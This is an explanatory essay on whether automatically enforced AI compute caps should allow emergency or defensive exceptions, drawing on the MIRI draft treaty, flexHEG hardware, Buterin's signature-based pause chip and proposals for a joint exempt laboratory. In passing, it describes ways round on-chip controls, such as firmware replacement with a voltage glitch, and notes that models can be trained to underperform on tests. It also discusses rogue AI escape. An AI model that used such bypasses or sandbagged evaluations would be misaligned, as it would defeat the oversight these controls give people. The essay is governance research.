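# Emergency and defensive exceptions to automatically enforced compute limits

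## How an automatic compute limit works and where an exception would enter

A compute limit caps the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI system. Several groups of researchers have proposed such limits as the core of an international agreement on advanced AI. Under some of these proposals, the chips themselves would stop a training run at the agreed figure, without waiting for a court or an inspector. No such limit is in force anywhere, but the proposals raise a question familiar from other kinds of law, which is what should happen when somebody has a good reason to break the rule.

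In a hypothetical case, a health ministry owns 1,000 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, and during an outbreak its scientists start training a model to help design treatments. They expect to need 3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, which would take that many chips about five weeks. The cap is 10^24, so the chips stop on the twelfth day. The ministry says the work is urgent, and it may well be right, but the circuit that stopped the run only compares the number of operations with the cap. A government using the outbreak as cover to build a forbidden system would own the same chips and make the same claim, so it could also try any procedure that lets the ministry continue.

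### What the limit counts

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of a training run. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a machine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because regulators need FLOP for training runs and FLOPS for clusters of chips.

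Developers spend computation on a model at several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Post-training then adjusts it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says a model learns at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Inference is the use of the finished model and does not change it, so a cap on training does not limit inference. If the health ministry could do its work by running an existing model, it would need no exception from the cap.

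The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has published a full draft treaty that limits computation, though its drafters say they would rather limit capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Tests on the finished model come late, and Al Ramiah and colleagues add that a test for known dangers cannot catch a failure nobody has thought of. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a test. The operations in a training run, however, can be counted while the run is still going.

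A count of operations does not show what a computation is for. The limit therefore applies equally to a model of viral proteins and a general-purpose agent if they use the same number of operations, and most of the demand for exceptions arises for this reason.

### The MIRI thresholds

The MIRI draft of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states, with a technical body to run the rules from day to day. Its main figures are these:

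| Rule | Applies above | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance report, approval and monitoring of a training run | 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days |
| Ban on post-training | 10^23 FLOP | about 73 days |
| Ban on training | 10^24 FLOP | about 2 years |
| Chips must sit at a declared, monitored site | 16 H100-equivalents | – |

The last row explains the times in the others. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at half precision. It can do about twice as many at eight-bit precision, but Scher and colleagues assume that a real training run keeps the chips busy only half the time, so the effective rate is about the same. Sixteen chips then deliver about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, the owner of an undeclared cluster of this size, worth around $500,000 in 2025, could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in roughly 630,000 seconds, or a little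 over a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. The drafters picked 16 chips partly for this reason and partly because smaller clusters are so hard to find.

The ban would immediately prohibit training at a scale that developers have already reached. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the permitted amount, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10^24. Many of their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) are public, so the draft does not prohibit their use, but it counts any further training of them as post-training, which has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. In an emergency, this ceiling may matter more than the 10^24 limit, since adapting a strong existing model is often the quickest way to get a specialised tool.

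Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

### Inside a chip that enforces the rule

Inspectors can be slow, and a state can turn them away. The alternative is to build the limit into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for this called flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the design.

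The design places the AI chip, its memory and an auxiliary chip called the guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read data and instructions passing in either direction. It holds a secret cryptographic key, which it uses to sign statements about what the AI chip has done. Because a large training run uses thousands of chips, the guarantee processors also exchange signed messages and add up their compute counts. They can then produce a statement such as "this model took less than 10^24 FLOP" without revealing anything else about the model to a rival government.

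So far the device only reports. To make it enforce limits, its makers would load rules into the guarantee processor's firmware, the low-level program that runs on it, and the processor would block work that breaks them. In the ministry's data centre, the combined count would reach 10^24 on the twelfth day and the guarantee processors would stop the run. Drilling into the enclosure would not help, because tampering would wipe the keys. In the stricter version, it would also blow many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, leaving it permanently useless.

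*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies that a device's rules can be updated only if enough of the parties named in advance have authorised the change. Those parties might be the chip's owner alone or a group of states. Permission to operate can also expire. If the device does not receive a new update at a set interval, for example every three months, the guarantee processor blocks the chip. This forces chip owners to stay up to date and gives whoever signs the updates power over them.

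Two kinds of agreement could use this hardware. In a verification agreement, the chips prove what they did but don't block anything. In a ruleset agreement, the parties build the rules into the chips and can change them only with the required signatures. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, because a party that broke open many devices could not hide it. A ruleset agreement restricts future use, so it needs an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get around the rules. Otherwise, a state could comply only until it chose to remove the mechanism.

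An exception would enter these agreements at opposite ends. Under a verification agreement the ministry simply runs its model. The other parties learn that it went over the limit, and the argument about whether the emergency was real comes afterwards, among diplomats. Under a ruleset agreement the argument has to come first, because the run cannot continue until the required parties have signed something. They could sign a higher cap for everyone, or a licence for one run on one set of chips. The flexHEG specification calls for an accurate clock in each device, so the licence could also lapse on a given date without anyone having to revoke it. (Which kind of agreement holds up better under strain is a separate dispute.)

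### What exists and what is still a design

Nobody had built the whole system when its designers described it in April 2025, but some of its parts were already in commercial use. Many chips had Secure Boot, which lets a device run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Nvidia sold AI chips with confidential computing, a form of hardware encryption that also provides some proof of how a machine is configured. This feature did not yet cover work spread across several chips, which is necessary for counting the compute used in a large training run. Modified firmware might also have made existing chips depend on periodic authorisation from a regulator, a rough version of the expiry rule.

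None of this would stop a determined state. On an unprotected device, an attacker with physical access can replace the firmware and apply a jolt of voltage at the instant the chip checks the signature, which makes the check pass. The enclosure, the dedicated guarantee processor and the many-signature update process were still proposals. Petrie and Aarne estimated that if manufacturers integrated the hardware into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace older ones in frontier development. If work had started in April 2025, that would have happened in late 2028 at the earliest and possibly not until 2033. Retrofitting existing machines would be quicker but less secure, and Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

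Later in 2025 the outlook had not improved much. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who favour FLOP caps in hardware, acknowledged that not all such mechanisms were ready to deploy. Scher and colleagues cited a 2024 estimate that chip controls able to resist a capable state would take two to five years, and said they knew of no significant progress since. These judgements all date from 2025 and may understate what chip makers have done since.

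The MIRI draft starts with human inspectors, who get continuing physical access to declared sites, alongside tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. On-chip mechanisms, including remote deactivation, are options for the technical body to adopt as they mature. Where no method gives enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. At first, then, the limit would not be automatic as it is in the invented case. An inspector can at least listen to the ministry, but can also be deceived or bullied, and that weakness makes on-chip enforcement attractive.

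### Why a fixed cap loosens

Under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, the strongest permitted model would still improve each year, because better methods and data produce more capability from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If progress continued at that rate after the signing, a legal run two years later would match one that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, and after five years it would match one that needed about 2.4 × 10^26. To hold capability constant, the coalition would have to divide the cap by three every year. It would also have to reduce the size limit for undeclared clusters at the same rate, from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years. The drafters therefore restrict research into AI methods as well as the size of training runs.

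It is uncertain how fast a cap of this size would loosen. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published recipes and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year, well below the threefold estimate. But 10^19 is a hundred thousand times smaller than the MIRI cap, and many improvements help little at small scale and much more at large scale, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. The small experiments therefore probably understate how fast a 10^24 FLOP cap would loosen, while a rate measured on the largest models would probably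 overstate it. A treaty that banned research only on new architectures would have missed most of the gain Patel and Han measured, but MIRI's definition of training methods includes data curation and generation.

Recent evidence of faster progress comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times faster (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

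Loss falls both when a developer trains on more computation and when it finds better methods. A FLOP cap stops only the first, so this jump does not mean that a cap would loosen seven times faster. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research together and used computing power that had been idle. If so, part of the jump is a one-off, and part could not have happened under a cap. But a cap would not stop progress from accumulated research, which can evidently arrive all at once. A METR employee, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to gains in efficiency, and therefore prefers loss to computation as a basis for pacing.

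Pachocki wants loss to become a shared measure for safety standards. A limit based on loss would capture improvements in pretraining methods that a FLOP count misses, but it would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. A MIRI-type FLOP cap does count reinforcement learning, because MIRI's draft defines training as any process that adjusts a model's parameters.

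As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute achieves more. If the cap stays fixed, more urgent work fits under it and fewer emergencies need special permission, but the cap also does less to keep dangerous systems out of reach. If the coalition keeps lowering the cap to compensate, the pressure for exceptions never eases. An exception defined in FLOP also becomes more permissive over time, so permission to use 10^25 operations allows more in the third year of an agreement than in the first.

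### Four things that people call exceptions

Much of the disagreement over exceptions comes from using the word "exception" for several different legal devices. The MIRI draft is a useful example because it handles each of them differently.

A carve-out is a standing permission for a named kind of use, granted in advance and without requiring a crisis. The draft lets its technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general judges safe. Carve-outs may include supervised training above 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China can each veto any carve-out. If the ministry's model had fallen within an existing medical carve-out, the chips would never have stopped, but someone would have had to define the permitted work beforehand, precisely enough to exclude everything else.

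An emergency exception is temporary permission to exceed the limit because of an urgent threat. The draft has no such clause for training, but it has one for moving chips. Moving them normally requires 14 days' notice and prior approval, but in an emergency the owner may move them and notify the coalition as soon as practicable. The nearest equivalent for computation is in the rules on thresholds. The director-general may change a FLOP threshold immediately if inaction would pose a security risk, and the change stands for thirty days unless the United States or China vetoes it. The drafters were presumably thinking of lowering the cap quickly, but the wording doesn't limit the power to that. Raising the threshold would give the ministry time to finish, since its chips would need about 23 days for the remaining 2 × 10^24 operations. The increase would also apply to everyone else, unless the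 technical body attached conditions.

A defensive exception is meant to counter an opponent, either a hostile actor or a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and is hard or impossible to bring back under it. Unlike a virus, a hostile government might read the application for an exemption. If the proposed defence is a more capable AI system, the computation may also be very close to what the limit exists to prevent. The MIRI draft's article on "Protective Actions" instead allows states to respond to credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence with sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The article does not give a state the right to exceed the training limit itself.

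Withdrawal ends the obligation altogether. Under the draft, a state may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula taken from older arms treaties, but it must give twelve months' notice, which is far too slow for an epidemic. Leaving would not free the state's hardware either, because the state must surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment during those twelve months, and it remains a possible target of protective actions afterwards. Under a ruleset agreement, a withdrawing state's chips would also keep enforcing the last rules they received, then stop working once the update interval ran out.

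## The case for allowing no exceptions

Some advocates of a compute limit would refuse an exception to the health ministry, an army or an international laboratory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took this position in a 2023 essay for TIME magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum calls for a ceiling on training compute that falls over the years, with "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries."

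Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a short treaty on similar lines in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It would forbid states to develop, possess or use AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Its article on emergencies deals with dangerous AI systems and obliges states to rehearse stopping one. No article lets a state exceed the cap, and withdrawal takes six months. The cap itself could change. Miotti expects states to lower it as algorithms improve, and a future agency could lift it on compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Such changes would apply to every state, whereas the no-exceptions position excludes permission for one party to exceed the cap while it still binds the rest.

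### The threshold dilemma

An online commenter on Miotti's draft argued that it should not matter who does the training. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, without losing control of it. If so, an army's system can escape as easily as a company's, whatever security surrounds it. Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, similarly argues in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, that superintelligence developed anywhere threatens people everywhere.

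The commenter then posed a dilemma about where to set the cap. If it is so low that a developer could certainly exceed it without danger, governments will want to exceed it for critical projects. If it is high enough to leave room for doubt, nobody can safely exceed it, including the multinational consortium whose exemption the commenter opposed. The commenter preferred to declare some level of compute too dangerous for anyone: "Not to ensure national security, not to cure cancer, no." The commenter thought people could accept that, but not a rule that lets a supposedly more responsible group build what everyone else may not.

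The dilemma is convincing if the cap is set exactly where danger begins, but neither Miotti nor MIRI clearly sets it there. Developers have already passed 10^24 FLOP many times without disaster, and DeepSeek-V3 took about as much computation as the health ministry wants. If the legal cap is below the point where danger begins, an exception could allow computation above the cap without reaching that point. Similarly, ambulances may break the speed limit because legislators set it well below the speed at which a competent driver loses control.

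A defender of the flat rule can answer that nobody knows where the gap ends, and that it shrinks as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the rate that MIRI's drafters use, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP three years after the signing would match one of about 8 × 10^25 at the start. The defender also does not have to think disaster is likely. Suppose the ministry's model has an even chance of saving ten million people, or five million lives in expectation. With a world population of eight billion, expected deaths would exceed expected lives saved if the chance that the run kills everyone were above 1 in 1,600. A good safety record cannot easily rule out a risk that small. Even if every run past 10^24 FLOP carried a risk of 1 in 100, developers would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing a hundred runs without disaster.

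The capabilities of existing models are better evidence than a count of uneventful runs, though, and nobody has shown that a model like DeepSeek-V3 could take over anything. The argument is therefore weak against runs that modestly exceed a low cap, at least in the early years, but strong against runs near or beyond the largest completed so far. It also assumes that the exempt model is general enough to be dangerous, which a model of viral proteins may not be.

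### What is left after an emergency run

A model built under a temporary licence still exists after the licence expires. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, therefore thinks governments should decide what to forbid before anyone builds it. He writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), "Developing systems and then deciding whether they are deeply unsafe is a dangerous road." He warns that developers who have spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, that others will be tempted to leak or steal it, and that a capability is very hard to roll back once it has spread.

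For the ministry, this means a five-week permission could have permanent results. The chips might obey the cap again on the agreed day while a copy of the weights sat on a disk in another country. If the model itself had escaped, ending the permission would not stop it. Yudkowsky writes, in an essay quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*, that after a mistake of this sort humanity does not "dust itself off and try again", because nobody is left.

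Aguirre's prohibition covers systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He thinks such a system might turn out well if its builders worked carefully, under an agreement among many parties, and kept it from improving itself into superintelligence. But he says those conditions do not hold now, and that building AGI without them would very probably bring some mixture of social breakdown, war between great powers and loss of control. He compares controlling a superintelligence to running a company whose other employees all work a hundred times faster than the chief executive. Humanity might one day decide to build more powerful systems, but only deliberately and as a whole. An emergency makes such a decision harder because it leaves little time for careful engineering or consultation.

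He proposes a hard cap on the computation used to train a model and a limit on how fast the finished system may run, both partly enforced in hardware. The speed limit matters in a crisis because, under a cap on training alone, a government could respond to an outbreak by running its existing models on every chip it owned.

Deaths in an epidemic are also irreversible, which weakens the irreversibility argument. The argument gives priority to the AI risk only if that risk is to everyone, or nearly everyone, so that no survivors could correct the mistake. For a narrow medical model, the epidemic may well be the greater risk. The parties could also reduce the danger of theft by keeping the weights encrypted inside sealed hardware and erasing them on a set date. These measures would not help against a system that had already escaped, and erasure would depend on the state that requested the exception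 giving up a model it might have come to rely on.

### A promise made before the crisis

An outbreak has visible victims and a deadline, while experts dispute how likely one more training run is to cause harm. Ministers who can reopen the rule during an outbreak will find it very hard not to. Their rivals know this in advance, and if they expect ministers to relax the rule, it makes sense for them to stockpile chips and keep a plausible emergency ready. A government cannot give in to demands for an exception if it has no power to grant one, so that power has to be removed before an emergency begins.

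Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a device with this property in his January 2025 essay "d/acc: one year later" (translated on the site ChainCatcher as *Vitalik's new article*, 2025). D/acc stands for decentralised, democratic, differentiated defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin thinks military forces are the most likely source of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety law by default. A legal power to shut machines down would gradually acquire the same exemptions.

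Buterin would instead require industrial-scale AI hardware, though not consumer hardware, to contain a trusted chip that needs three signatures every week. Each would come from a different major international institution, at least one of them with no military affiliation. If any institution withheld its signature, the hardware would stop. The signatures would not name a device, so the same ones would work on every machine. He adds that the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true, showing that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. The signers then could not secretly pass a valid set to a favoured army.

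Technically, this differs only slightly from a selective system. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes chips that contain thousands of tiny security circuits. Each circuit generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and blocks part of the chip's work until it receives a licence signed for that number. Since the numbers practically never repeat, an authoriser can license one data centre without licensing the one next door. Petrie suggests that later versions might license only particular models or approved kinds of work, which would suit the health ministry. Buterin's signatures don't include a nonce, so they can't be used to make an exception for one user.

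In reply to a critic who called the plan naive, Buterin agreed that it would be very hard to achieve but argued that other ways of pausing AI are harder. According to Coinlive, he said that the key decisions come before the dangerous period, and that a defector would need months to manufacture new hardware, whereas otherwise it could secretly flip a few switches. Most states would probably need longer than that. Aguirre points out that one company, TSMC, makes the vast majority of the relevant chips, and another, ASML, makes the machines that etch them. But a state that had hidden a stock of older chips could defect without manufacturing new ones, because the older chips would lack the mechanism.

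### What all-or-nothing costs

Buterin wants his device to serve as a "soft pause" button, not to hold a permanent cap in place. It could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Bitcoinist quotes him as saying that he would choose it if convinced of the need for something "more 'muscular' than liability rules". In December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres, Buterin still preferred building the button to slowing AI development straight away, according to *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI* (Basu, 2025).

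If the outbreak comes during such a pause, the ministry's 1,000 H100s stop as soon as the last week's signatures run out. The ministry cannot use them even to run a finished model, which a cap on training would have allowed. To bring them back, all three institutions must agree to restart every covered machine in the world, including any that a rogue AI is using. Until then the ministry has only the hardware Buterin leaves outside the scheme, which is mostly consumer-grade. He considers this worthwhile in a fast confrontation with a runaway AI, since cutting available compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide the outcome in people's favour. That is presumably because the AI needs the chips more than they do. In an epidemic, the pause would deprive the ministry of compute without slowing the virus.

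An unintended stoppage is also a risk. In case a network failure cuts chips off from the licence issuer, Petrie proposes making each licence last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Buterin's signatures would be easier to deliver, because one broadcast could serve every machine. Losing the signing keys would be much worse than a network failure. In Petrie's design, an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently, so he wants several encrypted backups kept far apart. Buterin's design needs all three signatures, so losing a single institution's key would have the same effect.

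The same principle could apply to an ordinary compute cap, if the chips accepted only updates that set one limit for everybody. This would protect well against favouritism, because the ministry could finish its work only if the signers raised the cap to 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole world. The signers would have a strong reason to refuse, but if enough people were dying, they might raise it anyway, and the result would be more dangerous than one supervised run in one data centre.

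A stricter design would also take the choice away from the signers. Petrie's circuits hold their verification keys in read-only memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, and a chip maker could fix the cap in the same way. But a cap fixed this way normally could not be lowered either, and both Yudkowsky and Miotti want it to fall over time. A chip could perhaps accept only reductions, but the parties could not undo one made by mistake, and neither Buterin nor Petrie proposes this design.

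### Preparation as a substitute for exceptions

The best answer to the ministry is that it should prepare before the outbreak by training models within the cap, testing them without time pressure and storing them. The parties can also set the limit so that ordinary science rarely reaches it. Aguirre argues that "Tool AI", which stays under human control because it does not combine autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence, could transform medicine and be a real source of national defence. He thinks people could use such tools to achieve anything good that an AGI might invent. However, a limit based on a count of operations does not distinguish tools from other AI, so a large medical model would still need an exception. Someone holding the strictest view would object to that too, but the parties would at least be agreeing to it before an emergency, with time to examine the project.

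Buterin imagines what preparation could achieve in an epidemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught two earlier outbreaks. This time, a day after scientists identify the virus's genetic sequence, people's pocket air testers can detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility are due within weeks. Air filters have already slowed the spread. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester warns them and stay at home if they are infected. Within two months, an illness that might have been five times worse than Covid has died out. Nobody in the story rushes to train a large model. The story is fiction and proves nothing about what a real epidemic would require, but it shows that some preparation works even against an unknown disease, because an air filter removes a virus whether or not anyone has sequenced it.

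Preparation has to stay within the cap to be consistent with the rest of the case. A government that trained a much stronger model in advance and locked it away for emergencies would have created the kind of object that Aguirre fears somebody will steal or feel compelled to use. Miotti's treaty would forbid possessing it. The MIRI draft is more permissive, since it lets people keep using existing large models and adapt them with up to 10^23 FLOP. The ministry's chips would use up that allowance in about 28 hours, so the ministry could realistically use it to specialise a model that is already strong.

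The reply fails when the prepared tools cannot handle a new threat. A stored model may be of little use against a pathogen unlike anything in its training data, and testers cannot vet a defence against an attack nobody has thought of. An intelligent opponent makes such a threat more likely. A hostile government or a rogue AI can study the permitted defences and look for an attack they miss, and if it is breaking the cap, its own models will keep improving while the defenders' models stay within the limit. If 28 hours of adaptation is not enough and only a larger run would help, supporters of the flat rule have to accept the losses that result from keeping it.

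## The case for one jointly run exempt laboratory

Another position caps every state, company and army but lets one international institution exceed the cap. Andrea Miotti, whose draft treaty gives no state that right, also co-wrote the best-known plan for such an institution. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a laboratory that would be the only one in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Miotti and Akash Wasil combine the cap and the laboratory in *Taking control* (2023), where they argue that a global cap would free the laboratory from competition and let it study how to control powerful systems without hurrying.

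### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Member states would require cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP, which MIRI's drafters later chose for their ban. The consortium would start by experimenting with models at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the laboratory would begin at roughly twenty times the limit for everyone else.

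Before moving on to larger models, the laboratory would try to match existing capabilities with designs that people can interpret and whose limits they can prove. If that worked, it would slowly make the models more capable. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

Under the plan, powerful states such as the United States and China would champion the consortium. Any other country could join, but joining would not give it access to the most sensitive research. The laboratory would choose scientists for their expertise, screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to represent many countries. It would be in a neutral place, perhaps Singapore, and have no internet connection. Staff would work in separate compartments and could not take similar jobs after leaving.

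In return for accepting the cap, members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be scientific results from narrow systems, such as a cure for cancer, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. Economic gains from general-purpose systems might follow. The plan calls for a mechanism to divide them fairly but does not give a formula.

### Why Bengio wants several laboratories

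Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposes a related idea for defence in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He expects regulation to reduce the danger of rogue AI but not remove it, because some countries will have weak rules, armies and companies will neglect safety under competitive pressure, and criminals will ignore the law. He therefore wants a "Plan B", in which researchers build safe AI systems that can defend people against a rogue AI that is smarter than humans.

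Bengio proposes that a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies do this work, mostly with public money but independently of any government. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool computing resources. He does not propose a particular compute cap in the essay. He warns that if regulators let only a few laboratories work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls those laboratories may gain excessive power, and he designed the network to address that problem.

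Bengio wants several laboratories mainly to avoid a single point of failure. If one laboratory were far ahead and lost control of its best system, nobody would have a system to match it. Laboratories that shared their progress would have several systems at least as capable as the escaped one. This arrangement protects the other member countries if democracy collapses in one of them, because they would still have comparable AI. Bengio also thinks research goes faster when groups pursue different approaches, and he notes that governments may have to cooperate to deploy a defence, since computer viruses cross borders.

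The laboratories would share their work with one another but keep much of it from the public, because a rogue AI could read published defences and plan around them. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, in case a single site slows safety research, but they warn that a network would be harder to secure and control.

### Later versions

Several proposals add a second, higher limit that also binds the exempt laboratory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two, one by Tolga Bilge and one by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues. The most detailed recent plan is "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note its author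 calls work in progress.

| Proposal | Joint project's permission needed above | Limit on the joint project itself | Where the ministry's 3 × 10^24 FLOP run could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10^24 FLOP | Must stop if it cannot prove safety | Joint laboratory |
| Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory | 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Joint laboratory |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues' joint AI lab | "Tolerable" risk | "Unacceptable" risk, until adequate controls exist | Depends on the assessed risk |
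| Intelsat for AGI | 10^27 FLOP | A safety policy that members agree | The ministry's own data centre |

The Intelsat plan is also less strict than the others because the project could approve supervised runs above the threshold elsewhere. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

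Bengio has since co-authored a different kind of multinational plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which urges mid-sized economies to pool chips, researchers and data so they don't have to depend on American or Chinese models. The joint project would compete at the frontier, with no exemption from a cap. Its members would start well behind, since the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union about 5%.

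### What changes in an emergency

Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss emergencies, but their design suggests a solution for the health ministry. The ministry's own chips would stay stopped, but it would send its data to the joint laboratory, whose chips have been allowed to exceed the cap since the agreement began. If the laboratory had 20,000 H100s free, and they worked as efficiently as the ministry's, it could do the whole run in about 42 hours instead of five weeks. The laboratory might already have a model that only needed adapting.

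With a jointly run laboratory, nobody would have to authorise extra computation during an emergency, and no single state would hold the exception. A government that falsely claimed an outbreak would gain little, because it would receive a vaccine design and not a powerful model or a licence for its own chips. This is an advantage over any scheme in which the state claiming an emergency also runs the computation. This advantage would weaken if the consortium adopted a variant that Hausenloy and colleagues mention, a "compute bank" that outsiders use remotely, because the laboratory would then have to check what each user was really training.

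However, advance permission to train a model does not settle who may use it. Under the Intelsat plan, deploying a model is a major decision, so at least six of the nine founding governments would have to agree, and the United States could block it alone. The consortium would also vet its discoveries before releasing them. That might delay a vaccine design only briefly, since doctors would have to test the vaccine anyway. A defensive AI that had to act on networks around the world would be much harder to approve, and its operators would have to connect the isolated system to the internet during the crisis.

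The laboratory must also have models ready when an outbreak comes. Its exemption would be of little use if it had stopped building them because it could not prove them safe. The laboratory itself might not exist by then. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* argues that projects modelled on Intelsat or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, are less practical than government-supervised companies open to international investors, especially if AGI arrives soon.

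### If the laboratory loses control

The threshold dilemma applies here too, since international ownership does not make a dangerous training run safe. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. But they list a globally monitored project, along with a strong record of solving alignment problems, among the possible conditions for lifting their limits. They disagree with the consortium's supporters mainly about whether the laboratory should open before or after researchers make that progress on alignment.

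Supporters reply that a laboratory without competitors can work slowly and stop when it finds a problem. This would remove the danger of haste, but a patient team can still misunderstand its own system. Bilge's higher limit would help more, because it restricts how far the team can go before anyone notices a mistake.

Bengio replies that other laboratories could contain the failure. But having more laboratories also means more chances for one to fail. Suppose each has a 2% chance of losing control of a system and the failures are independent. With five laboratories, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.6%. If a failure at a single laboratory would always be catastrophic, the network is safer only if the other members can contain about four in five of its failures. Sharing research makes the comparison harder, because one flawed method could affect every laboratory at once, including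 those meant to contain the failure. Even equally capable laboratories might not be able to contain it. Scher and colleagues expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour the attacker.

A network would be better than one laboratory if its members used different methods and had tested their defences. Otherwise, the extra laboratories might add more risk than protection.

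### Theft

The only laboratory allowed to build the strongest models would be an obvious target for spies. A thief could run a stolen model without breaking the cap on training. Even leaked safety research could be dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a technique that gets the same capability from a smaller model. Someone who applied it to the largest existing models might make them much more powerful.

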